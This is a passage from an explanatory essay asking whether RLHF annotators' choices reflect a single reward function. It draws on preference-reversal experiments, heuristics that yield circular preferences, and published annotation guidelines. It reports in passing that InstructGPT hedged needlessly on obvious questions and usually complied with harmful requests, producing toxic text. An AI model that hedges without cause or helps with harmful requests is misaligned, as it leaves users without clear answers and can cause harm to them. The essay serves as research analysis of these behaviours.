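Udell describes shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents", not as an alternative to utility functions. In his view, a ranking of every possible world is far too large for a brain to hold, so the brain approximates it with a few shards, each covering one kind of concern. If the shards worked together perfectly, the person would behave roughly as if maximising a utility function. When they work together badly, the person might alternate between drinking heavily and carefully avoiding bars, depending on whether alcohol is in sight.

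Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, has tried to reconcile shards with a utility function by describing how shards could develop into one. Heuristics that work in familiar contexts give little guidance in new ones, so a person who can plan will try to work out what their heuristics are for, turn them into explicit goals, and decide how to trade those goals off. The further this process goes, the closer the person comes to having a utility function. Few people have finished it, and an annotator working through dozens of comparisons is unlikely to be reflecting in this way.

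Udell gives a similar account of moral philosophy, in which people look for one principle that agrees with all their intuitions in the cases those intuitions cover. Outside those cases, the intuitions leave the principle "completely undetermined". This suggests a problem for RLHF, because a reward model also has to score unfamiliar outputs. If Udell is right, annotators may have no existing preference about some of those outputs, and its scores for them would then reflect how the network happens to generalise.

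### Genes and values

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory using evidence from behaviour genetics. Twin studies suggest that genes account for a substantial part of the differences between people in political, religious and other values. Miller argues that this is hard to reconcile with a theory in which genes supply only crude rewards and people learn their values from experience.

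Turner had already replied to a similar objection from a reader of the original post. He pointed out that mathematical ability is also heritable, although evolution probably didn't build mathematics into the brain. Genes might affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are initially connected. Small differences could then lead people to different politics even if no gene codes for political views.

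This reply shows that heritable values are compatible with shard theory, but it makes the theory harder to test because it doesn't predict how heritable any particular value should be. The dispute is mostly about whether heuristics are learned. Innate heuristics could conflict with one another as easily as learned ones, and either kind could be consistent, so twin studies cannot show whether people choose as if they had a reward function.

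### Prices that contradict choices

If someone has stable values for two options, they should prefer the same one however a researcher asks. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

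Participants first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. In two of the three experiments they named the lowest price they would sell the bet for, and in the other they named the highest price they would pay for it. In the third experiment, participants played the bets and kept their winnings, and the researchers explained at length why stating their true price was in their interest. The table shows how often people put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

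| Experiment | Participants | After choosing the safe bet | After choosing the risky bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| 2: buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| 3: selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

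Random errors can't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each person truly valued the safe bet more with probability p, both when choosing and when pricing, and made random errors at one rate in choosing and another in pricing. Under these assumptions, one can calculate p × (1 − p) from the results. This product can't exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no pair of error rates could have produced the data.

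The researchers argue that people use different heuristics for the two tasks. When pricing a bet, they start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk, but they don't reduce it enough. When choosing, they can compare the two bets feature by feature, so the amount to win has no special role. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the risky bet's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more often people priced the risky bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes had almost no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

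Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people in the third experiment and urged them to remove the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so after the interviewer showed how she could exploit them, and two refused. In the transcript of one interview, a student values the risky bet at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, but would rather play the safe one. The interviewer sells him the risky bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for 401. He has lost 149 points and owns neither bet, and she could repeat the trades. He sees the problem, but still says that he would be happier playing the safe bet and that 399 points would be too little for the risky one. He says that lowering his price would only make him "look rational".

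Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in Las Vegas because critics could attribute the earlier results to the use of college students in a laboratory.

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering a question, so that it depends on how the question is asked. Preference reversals, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other, are strong evidence that people construct at least some of their preferences, and that no single internal value causes all their judgments. They are weaker evidence against RLHF, which usually collects only choices. A person's choices could fit one reward function and their prices another, with no circular preferences in either. But a developer who combined comparisons with numerical ratings might be combining two functions, and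 one who used only comparisons would still need a reason to think that choices, rather than ratings, reflect what people value.

### Value as rank in memory

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, went further and proposed that people have no stable internal scale of value at all. In their theory, a person judges an amount by comparing it with a few others, some from the current situation and some from memory. Each comparison shows only which of the two is larger. The amount's subjective value is its relative rank,

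value = (R − 1) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of amounts in the sample, including the one being judged, and R is its position counting up from the smallest. If someone considers a payment of £50 and remembers payments of £5, £10, £20 and £60, then R is 4, N is 5 and the value is 0.75. If they remember £60, £100, £200 and £400 instead, the value of the same £50 is 0.

Stewart and colleagues used this to explain why extra money matters less the more of it there is, a pattern that economists usually build into the utility function. Their explanation doesn't require people to have such a function in their heads. In a year's sample of payments into accounts at a large British bank, they found many small payments and few large ones. Fewer remembered payments therefore fall between £500 and £1,000 than between £0 and £500, so a payment of £1,000 has less than twice the subjective value of one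 of £500.

The theory implies that an RLHF annotator's preference could depend on what they have just read. Suppose answer X scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for helpfulness, answer Y scores 6 for both, and the annotator adds the two relative ranks. If the last four answers scored 3, 7, 7 and 7 for accuracy and 1, 2, 3 and 5 for helpfulness, X gets 1 + 0.75 and Y gets 0.25 + 1, so the annotator prefers X. If they scored 1, 2, 3 and 7 for accuracy and 1, 5, 5 and 5 for helpfulness, X gets 1 + 0.25 and Y gets 0.75 + 1, so the annotator prefers Y. With either set of memories held fixed, the sum of the ranks is a reward function, but the memories change from one comparison to the next.

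The best test of this prediction did not support it. In *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin analysed the choices of 728 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each worker made 60 choices involving either mostly low or mostly high payments, then six test choices that were the same for everyone. The prediction was that workers who had seen mostly low payments would find the larger payments in the test more impressive and so take more risks. They took the riskier option 45% of the time, compared with 44% for workers who had seen mostly high payments. The results were about 12 times more likely if the earlier payments had no effect than if they had one.

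The same experiment found that the way the options were described had a large effect. Half the participants saw them as gambles and the other half as jobs on the website, with the same payments and probabilities of being paid. Among people with little experience of the site, those who saw jobs took the riskier option about 60% of the time, compared with less than 30% for those who saw gambles. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have believed they could improve their chances of payment by working carefully. If so, describing the options as jobs changed their beliefs about the odds but not necessarily their values. The study counts against one theory of how people construct preferences, at least for choices between two options, but it doesn't show that choices are independent of context.

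### Looking for value in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for a scale of value in the brain. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is as likely to choose one drop of its favourite juice as three drops of the other, one can infer that it values a drop of the favourite three times as much. The researchers used these ratios to put all the offers on one scale, and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others in proportion to the value of the offer the monkey chose. Their firing did not depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose.

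This is the most direct evidence that something in the brain computes a value and that choices follow from it. The monkeys were comparing different goods, and the neurons seemed to represent the value of each on a single scale, as a reward function would.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) argue that the brain does not normally choose by computing values of this kind. Many things rise and fall with the value of an option, including how closely an animal attends to it and how vigorously the animal acts, so a neuron that responds to one of these will also appear to track value. They add that an animal can learn which action to take in each situation without working out what each option is worth. Heuristics can also produce choices without assigning values. An experimenter could still calculate values from the resulting behaviour and find neurons whose activity correlates with them.

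To settle the dispute, researchers would have to show that the signals cause choices and keep the same scale across different tasks. Even then, the result might not apply to annotators. A monkey that chooses between two juices hundreds of times has good reason to learn an exchange rate between them, but an annotator may compare two answers about pensions only once. Even if the brain does compute a value for each option, it could construct that value on the spot, in a way that depends on the alternatives.

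### Choosing a rule to fit the task

If people do use heuristics, they seem to have several and to switch between them. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) began with a computer simulation that compared ten ways of choosing. The most thorough multiplied each feature of an option by its importance and added up the results. This is a reward function, and the researchers used it as the standard of accuracy, scoring it 100% and random choice 0%. They measured effort by counting small mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers.

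Some shortcuts came close to the full calculation. When the features were of similar importance, adding them up without weights scored 89% with about half the effort. When a few features mattered much more than the rest, looking only at the most important one scored about 90% with about 40% of the effort. Under severe time limits, some shortcuts did better than the full calculation. In one setting, the full calculation's score fell from 100% to about 20% because time ran out before it had considered every option. The score for a rule that discarded options with a low score on the most important feature, then on the next, fell only from 69% to 56%.

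Payne and colleagues then tested 16 students on 40 choices between gambles, with a 15-second limit on half of the choices. The students moved a mouse to open boxes on a screen that hid the probabilities and payoffs, so the researchers could see what information they used and in what order. With no time limit, the students opened boxes 35 times per choice on average. With the limit, they opened boxes about 17 times, looked at each one more briefly, and spent a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they were more inclined to compare all the gambles on a single outcome than to study one gamble at a time.

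Annotators also work quickly, as they did in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. If they behave like these students, the rule they use to choose a label may depend on how much time they have and how the two answers differ. Changing their pay or schedule could then change the reward model.

A defender of the reward function can use the same findings. The shortcuts did well because they usually picked the option that the full calculation would have picked, and people switched between them in sensible ways. So annotators might have a reward function and use heuristics to approximate it with less effort. But Payne and colleagues chose the weights in their simulation and judged the students by expected winnings, so they did not show that the students had weights of their own. Researchers can't separate an annotator's values from the shortcuts used to act on them by looking at choices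 alone.

### A sensible rule with circular results

One of the ten rules in the simulation was to rank options by their most important feature, or by the next most important if they differed only slightly on the first. An annotator could easily use such a rule, for example by choosing the more accurate answer if the accuracy scores differ by 2 or more, and the more helpful one otherwise.

| Answer | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
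|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 |

A and B differ by only 1 in accuracy, so the annotator chooses B, which is more helpful. B and C also differ by 1, so the annotator chooses C. But A and C differ by 2, so the annotator chooses A. A reward function for these choices would need r(B) > r(A), r(C) > r(B) and r(A) > r(C). Together these imply r(A) > r(A), so no such function exists.

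As in the robot instructions for Hopper, the preferences form a circle because several differences too small to affect a choice can add up to one that does. In terms of shards, the accuracy shard becomes active only when the gap in accuracy is large enough, so its support for A depends on which option A is compared with.

The harm from circular preferences depends on the scores. Here, adding the two scores gives every answer 10, so it hardly matters which one the annotator picks. But if the helpfulness scores of A, B and C were 1, 9 and 10, the annotator would make the same choices. They would then take A over C, giving up 9 points of helpfulness to gain 2 of accuracy, even though they preferred B to A and C to B.

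A different heuristic can also produce cyclic preferences without any threshold. Suppose an annotator chooses the answer that scores higher on more features, and three answers are scored on accuracy, clarity and tone, in that order. The first scores 3, 1 and 2, the second 2, 3 and 1, and the third 1, 2 and 3. The first beats the second on accuracy and tone, the second beats the third on accuracy and clarity, and the third beats the first on clarity and tone.

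Many other heuristics are consistent, including always picking the longer answer. If an annotator picks the more accurate answer and uses helpfulness only to break exact ties, the reward function 100 × accuracy + helpfulness reproduces those choices for whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The threshold rule also becomes consistent if the annotator sorts answers into two fixed groups, with accuracy scores of 9 or 10 in the top group and 7 or 8 in the bottom group, and uses helpfulness only to choose within a group. The annotator then ranks the answers A, C, B, and the preferences no longer form a circle.

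These consistent rules can all score each answer separately before comparing them. Circular choices become possible when the annotator compares the answers feature by feature and the features that count depend on how the two answers compare. RLHF may encourage this by showing the answers side by side, and Payne and colleagues found some signs that people shift towards this kind of comparison when they have less time. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people made circular choices between gambles he had designed to produce them, though later researchers disputed his analysis. With ordinary pairs of answers, an annotator who used the threshold rule would make circular choices only if many answers had similar accuracy and the more accurate ones tended to be less helpful.

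## The case that annotators' labels follow company instructions

An annotator who picks the more accurate of two answers may care about accuracy or may just be following the guidelines of the company that pays them, and the label is the same either way. This half of Lang's objection is easier to examine than the half about heuristics, because several companies have published their instructions to annotators.

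### OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows written requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. For each prompt, a contractor rated four to nine responses for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 7, then ranked them.

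The guidelines called for helpful, truthful and harmless responses, and gave examples of each. Being helpful included not assuming that "football" means American football. Being truthful included correcting a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, since she didn't.

The guidelines also included a rule for conflicts between these aims. For most tasks, the more truthful and harmless response should rank higher. The more helpful one should rank higher only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as giving medical advice. If someone applies this rule to one pair at a time, it can produce circular preferences in the same way as the accuracy-threshold rule, because it depends on words like "much" and "slightly".

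OpenAI's method would have hidden any such circle. If the rule favours B over A, C over B and A over C, a contractor who has to rank all three in one list must break the rule somewhere. OpenAI then split each list into pairs, so a list of nine responses gave up to 36 comparisons, all consistent with one another. Contractors had also given every response a numerical score just before ranking. These labels are therefore transitive partly because of how OpenAI collected them, and are poor evidence that the contractors' preferences were transitive beforehand.

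The guidelines left some room for the contractors' own preferences. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The guidelines ended with an instruction to use their best judgment.

### One team, two sets of priorities

Those guidelines come from the final evaluation of the models. When contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues say that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that putting them first in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request.

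Suppose a user asks for a fake medical certificate, and response P provides one while response Q declines. A careful contractor would rank P higher under the training instructions and Q higher under the evaluation instructions. A reward function that fits the training labels would have r(P) > r(Q), and one that fits the evaluation labels would have r(Q) > r(P), even if the contractor's own opinion of forged certificates never changed.

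Ouyang and colleagues don't report having the same people label the same responses under both sets of instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the trained models behaved much as expected from the training instructions. They usually did what the user asked even when it could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

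OpenAI also told contractors to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was fairly obvious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the instruction led contractors to favour hedging, and that the reward model learned this preference.

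OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent. If the training data combine labels made under different versions, a single reward function may fit them imperfectly even if every contractor exactly followed the version in use at the time.

### Anthropic's two questions

Anthropic gave its annotators much less guidance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Annotators chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

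But Anthropic still decided what annotators were asked. In one task, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to get the model to produce something harmful and chose the *more harmful* response, and Anthropic treated the rejected response as the better one. Someone who picked the more detailed plan for a bank robbery was following instructions, and presumably didn't want chatbots to give out such plans.

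Reward models that learned mainly from one task did much worse than chance on the other. The two tasks involved different conversations, but this would still be surprising if both sets of labels reflected one general preference about responses. A reward model trained on both sets did well on both, especially if it was large, presumably because the conversation indicated which standard to apply. So one function could represent both sets of labels, although annotators had answered a different question for each. However, models trained on both sets were slightly underconfident, while those trained only on the helpfulness labels predicted the probability of each choice very accurately.

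Annotators also didn't always follow the few instructions they had. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses with broken web links. The researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. If an annotator cares about honesty but doesn't click the link, their label will follow neither the company's standard nor their own.

### Screening, training and filtering

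Companies use several methods to get labels that match their guidelines. Before hiring candidates, OpenAI had them rank responses and flag sensitive text, and researchers compared the results with their own answers. The cutoff was about 75% agreement on each task, though the researchers applied it flexibly. This kind of test selects people who already judge as the researchers do or quickly learn to. OpenAI then trained the successful candidates, who could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

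Roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Anthropic kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and didn't select for agreement.

The chip company NVIDIA has published several datasets of comparisons, with progressively stricter checks. Annotators for the first, HelpSteer, had to take a training course and pass trial assignments before they could join, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). That paper's dataset contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better) and justified the score in a sentence or two. They could not rate the responses as tied, but they could say that neither was valid.

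NVIDIA's guidelines required annotators who compared computer code to consider whether it had enough explanatory comments and followed an established style. An annotator who found such comments distracting was still supposed to count them in a response's favour. For prompts in languages other than English, annotators had to penalise responses in the wrong language.

Three to five people labelled each pair, and NVIDIA kept the three scores that were closest together. It dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points, or if any annotator said that neither response was valid. For example, if five people gave scores of −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, NVIDIA would keep 2, 2 and 3 and record a rounded average of 2. The dataset would show the second response as better, with no sign that two of the five had clearly preferred the first.

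The remaining labels agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, which can have a large effect. If five people ignored the responses and flipped coins to choose between −2 and 2, at least three would always match, so the filtered labels would agree perfectly. NVIDIA's annotators were surely more careful than that, but the figure overstates how much they agreed. The labels NVIDIA removed would be the most useful for finding out whether annotators share a reward function.

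### Whose preferences the labels express

OpenAI's researchers accept much of this criticism. Ouyang and colleagues write that the instructions, the fact that the work was a paid job, and who the employer was all influenced the contractors' preferences. They add that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases.

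*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures how much annotators' labels depend on the question they are asked. It uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which each pair of responses is labeled for which is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. From each set of labels, the researchers worked out how much priority people seemed to give to 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The helpfulness labels ranked 26% of pairs of principles in a different order from the overall labels, and the safety labels 32%. (Identical rankings would give 0% and opposite ones 100%.) People's apparent priorities therefore changed considerably with the question, even though the responses were the same.

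A reward function could still represent labels that follow company instructions. People can judge by different standards when asked, as a teacher does when marking an essay for spelling and then for argument, and their scores on each standard may be consistent. But a high reward would then show only that a response met the company's standard.

A researcher can't separate the company's influence from the annotator's own taste using the labels alone. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B by 1 point, but the guidelines favour B by 2. If the two effects add up, the reward difference is −1, and under the Bradley-Terry model the annotator picks A 27% of the time. A second annotator who has no guidelines and prefers B by 1 point would pick A equally often. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to change the instructions and see whether the labels changed.

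### Do instructions make annotators agree?

If Lang is right that company instructions make annotators more alike, annotators with stricter guidance should agree more often.

| Project | Selection and guidance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training annotators | Screening test, detailed guidelines | 72.6% with each other |
| InstructGPT, second group | Same suppliers, no screening test | 77.3% with each other |
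| Anthropic | Brief instructions, checks on writing quality | About 63% with researchers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Guidelines, required qualifications for specialist tasks, filtered labels | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

The low figure for Anthropic fits Lang's prediction, but it measures annotators' agreement with researchers, not with each other. It also comes from about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample of the data. The InstructGPT figures are more comparable with each other. People who had not taken the screening test agreed more often than those who had passed it, by more than the margins of error of about 1.5 points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if screening helped. This comparison concerns only the screening test, and doesn't show how often people would have agreed without any guidelines.

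Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on some contractors could predict the choices of others. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by the contractors left out of training, compared with 72.4% for those included. So most of what the models learned applied to the whole team, which is good evidence that the contractors' standards overlapped. The overlap could have come from the guidelines, the hiring test, or things that most people like in an answer.

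Anthropic's results suggest that some of the overlap doesn't depend on detailed instructions. Its largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained on the annotators' choices. One explanation is that the annotators roughly shared a standard but made individual errors in applying it, and training on all their choices averaged out many of those errors.

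Annotators may also seem alike because the responses they compare are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers selected three of the responses to reflect different values, such as traditional and secular ones, and the fourth was a language model's default response. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all of the models' responses favoured secular values and individual autonomy. In English, the models' responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

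In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If annotators are offered two secular replies, both groups may well choose the same one, and the data won't show their disagreement. A reward model could then predict both groups' choices and still give poor scores to religious replies, which it had never learned to compare with secular ones.

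When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they asked a model to write four responses that reflected diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people labelled each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can study disagreement that NVIDIA's filter would have removed. Responses chosen to differ probably produce more disagreement than ordinary use would, but the high agreement in other datasets may partly reflect a narrow range of responses.

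### How much written principles leave open

Instructions can make annotators alike only if they settle most comparisons. Buyl and colleagues tested this with two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of responses, they asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o which one better followed each of the 21 principles, or whether neither did. There were three possible results:

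- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: different principles favour different responses. Advice to take an aspirin may be more helpful, for example, while advice to see a doctor does more to refer the user to an expert.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either response.

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, which would not make annotators' labels differ much. If annotators split evenly on 20% of pairs and agreed on the rest, any two of them would still agree 90% of the time. Annotators are just as free to choose when the principles favor neither response, so the principles settle fewer comparisons than the rate of conflict alone suggests.

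A bigger problem for Lang's argument is that people often chose against the consensus, in 28.9% of the consensus cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Choosing at random would give 50%. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the annotators never saw the 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list leaves out.

GPT-4o's judgments of what some of the principles favour may also be wrong. When asked which response was better overall, GPT-4o contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since the consensus was its own. Two other capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, contradicted it in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's data, so some of the human departures may be reasonable differences of interpretation. A fairer test of Lang's claim would be to give annotators the written principles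 and compare their labels with those of people who had not seen them.

To study how people resolved conflicts, Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a priority, w, using the Bradley-Terry formula for principles instead of responses:

P(siding with principle c over principle d) = σ(w(c) − w(d)).

In Anthropic's data, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came last, which makes sense because they had been asked about harm. No principle took priority in every conflict. If all annotators weighed the principles the same way, a single reward function could include their judgment calls as well as the written rules. But the data combine many people's labels, so these priorities may be an average that describes few of those people.

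Reward models trained on the labels learned similar priorities. On Anthropic's data, the two that the researchers trained themselves put 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in a different order from the human labels. Of the language models trained with those reward models, one differed from the labels on 71% of pairs and the other on 44%, and training had not brought either closer. The researchers measured this by asking each language model which response was better, and a model's answers may not match how it writes. Still, a reward model can capture annotators' judgment without the language model trained with it learning to judge in the same way.

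### AI judges and rubrics

Companies have also handed some of the labelling to AI. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using written principles. No human annotator makes these comparisons, so the labels can't reveal an annotator's reward function. They depend on the principles and on how the model interprets them. Companies now also publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

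An AI judge that follows consistent principles can still produce circular preferences. In an earlier explanation of Claude's constitution, which Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic said that the model used one principle each time it compared two responses, and that each principle came up many times during training. For example, three principles might rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. If the judge picks a principle at random for each comparison, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No reward function fits these results, although each principle gives a consistent ranking. Annotators with different rankings cause the same problem when a company pools their labels.

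A judge can avoid this by scoring each response separately against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used human comparisons to train a model that writes a rubric for each research question. They collected more than 5,000 questions, each with two AI-written reports, and recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree. At least three experts compared each pair, and the majority decided the label.

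A language model then scored the reports on every criterion in a rubric. The total for a report is

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ),

where each w is the weight of a criterion and each v is the report's score on it, from 0 to 1. If the criteria are accuracy, coverage and readability, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, a report that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.76. One that scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.78 and wins. The rubric-writing model earned 1 point if its rubric gave the higher score to the report that the experts preferred, and lost 1 point if it didn't. It also earned points when another language model judged the rubric to be clear and complete. Once trained, its rubrics supplied the rewards for training systems that write reports.

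A rubric like this is a reward function that anyone can read, but its consistency comes from the formula, not from the experts. Their data could not have shown circular preferences, because there were only two reports for each question. Some function that takes the question into account would fit any set of labels of this kind. Predicting preferences on new questions is a better test, and there the learned rubrics matched the experts' preferences more often than generic rubrics did. This suggests that the experts shared some standards.

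Human labels remain important despite these changes. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, directly or through suppliers.

### What companies leave out

To know what the labels measure, an outsider would need the model specification, the instructions given to annotators, the tests annotators had to pass, and every label from before any filtering. Published accounts usually leave some of this out. The InstructGPT paper includes the guidelines for the final evaluation but only briefly describes the different priorities behind the training labels. Neither dataset that Buyl and colleagues studied came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they had to borrow their 21 principles from another project.

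Even the company that pays for the labels may not know how annotators learned to make them. Scale AI supplied most of NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, and their scores cluster around −2 and 2. Scores from the annotators for languages other than English, supplied by the translation company Translated, cluster around 0 after NVIDIA averages them. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. If Scale AI's training is the reason, a reward model trained on preference strength would treat one supplier's scoring habits as larger differences in quality.

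## The case that human values do not fit on one scale

An annotator could follow no company rules, take no shortcuts and still lack a reward function. Some of the things people value, such as freedom and security, may not trade off against each other at any rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, as part of a wider criticism of what they call the preferentist approach to AI. They describe it as a cluster of four claims, and think that most research on aligning AI with human values assumes at least two of them:

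- *Describing people*: people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- *Rationality*: being rational means maximising expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- *Serving one person*: an AI system is aligned with someone if it satisfies that person's preferences as well as it can.
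- *Serving many people*: an AI system is aligned with a group if it satisfies the group's combined preferences as well as it can.

RLHF theory depends most directly on the first claim, because without it there is no reward function for the comparisons to reveal.

### From reasons to preferences

A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Psychologists had found that people often construct preferences while answering a question, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people construct them from reasons and values in three steps. People first evaluate each option by standards such as honesty or kindness. They then commensurate, which means weighing these evaluations against each other to rank the options overall, if they can. Finally, they decide. When a choice is familiar, people can skip some of these steps out of habit.

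A comparison records which answer an annotator chose, but not why. Two annotators might choose the shorter of two answers about a medicine, one because a frightened patient could follow it more easily, and the other because the longer answer gets the dose wrong. If someone corrected the dose, the second annotator might switch to the longer answer and the first might not. Their original labels were identical, so a reward model trained on them would have no basis for predicting which reason applies to new comparisons.

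Having several values does not by itself rule out a single reward function. An annotator who always trades honesty against kindness at the same rate still has one, and so can an annotator whose rate varies. For example, someone may care less about extra kindness in an answer that is already kind, and a curved function can represent that. The argument against a single scale therefore depends on cases where people try to weigh their values and reach no overall ranking.

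Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they are at severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither country is better without thinking the two are equally good. Their preferences would then be incomplete, which violates the first von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom.

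### A gap is not a tie

Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or may have what the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) distinguishes the two by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when a dollar is added to the egg, even though they would rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone.

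A single number for each option can't express the gap. The person prefers neither the egg nor the album, so the two must have the same reward:

r(egg) = r(album).

They prefer the egg and a dollar to the egg alone, so

r(egg and dollar) > r(egg) = r(album).

The function therefore implies that they prefer the egg and a dollar to the album, which they don't.

Annotators' choices could show the same pattern. In the earlier example, annotators split evenly between a formal answer and a friendly one, and correcting a typo in the friendly answer probably made little difference to the split.

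Such a result would not prove a gap. Annotators who were indifferent at first might care about the typo just enough to choose the corrected answer 52% of the time instead of 50%, and a thousand comparisons would not reliably distinguish those rates. It would help to ask people whether they find two answers equally good or cannot compare them. Christiano and colleagues did let contractors say that they could not compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the training data.

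### Numbers for an undecided person

One way to represent a gap is to give each option a vector, a list with one number for each value. One option then beats another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. This produces a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. In the table, a small improvement in security makes the democracy better than before, but still not better or worse than the richer country.

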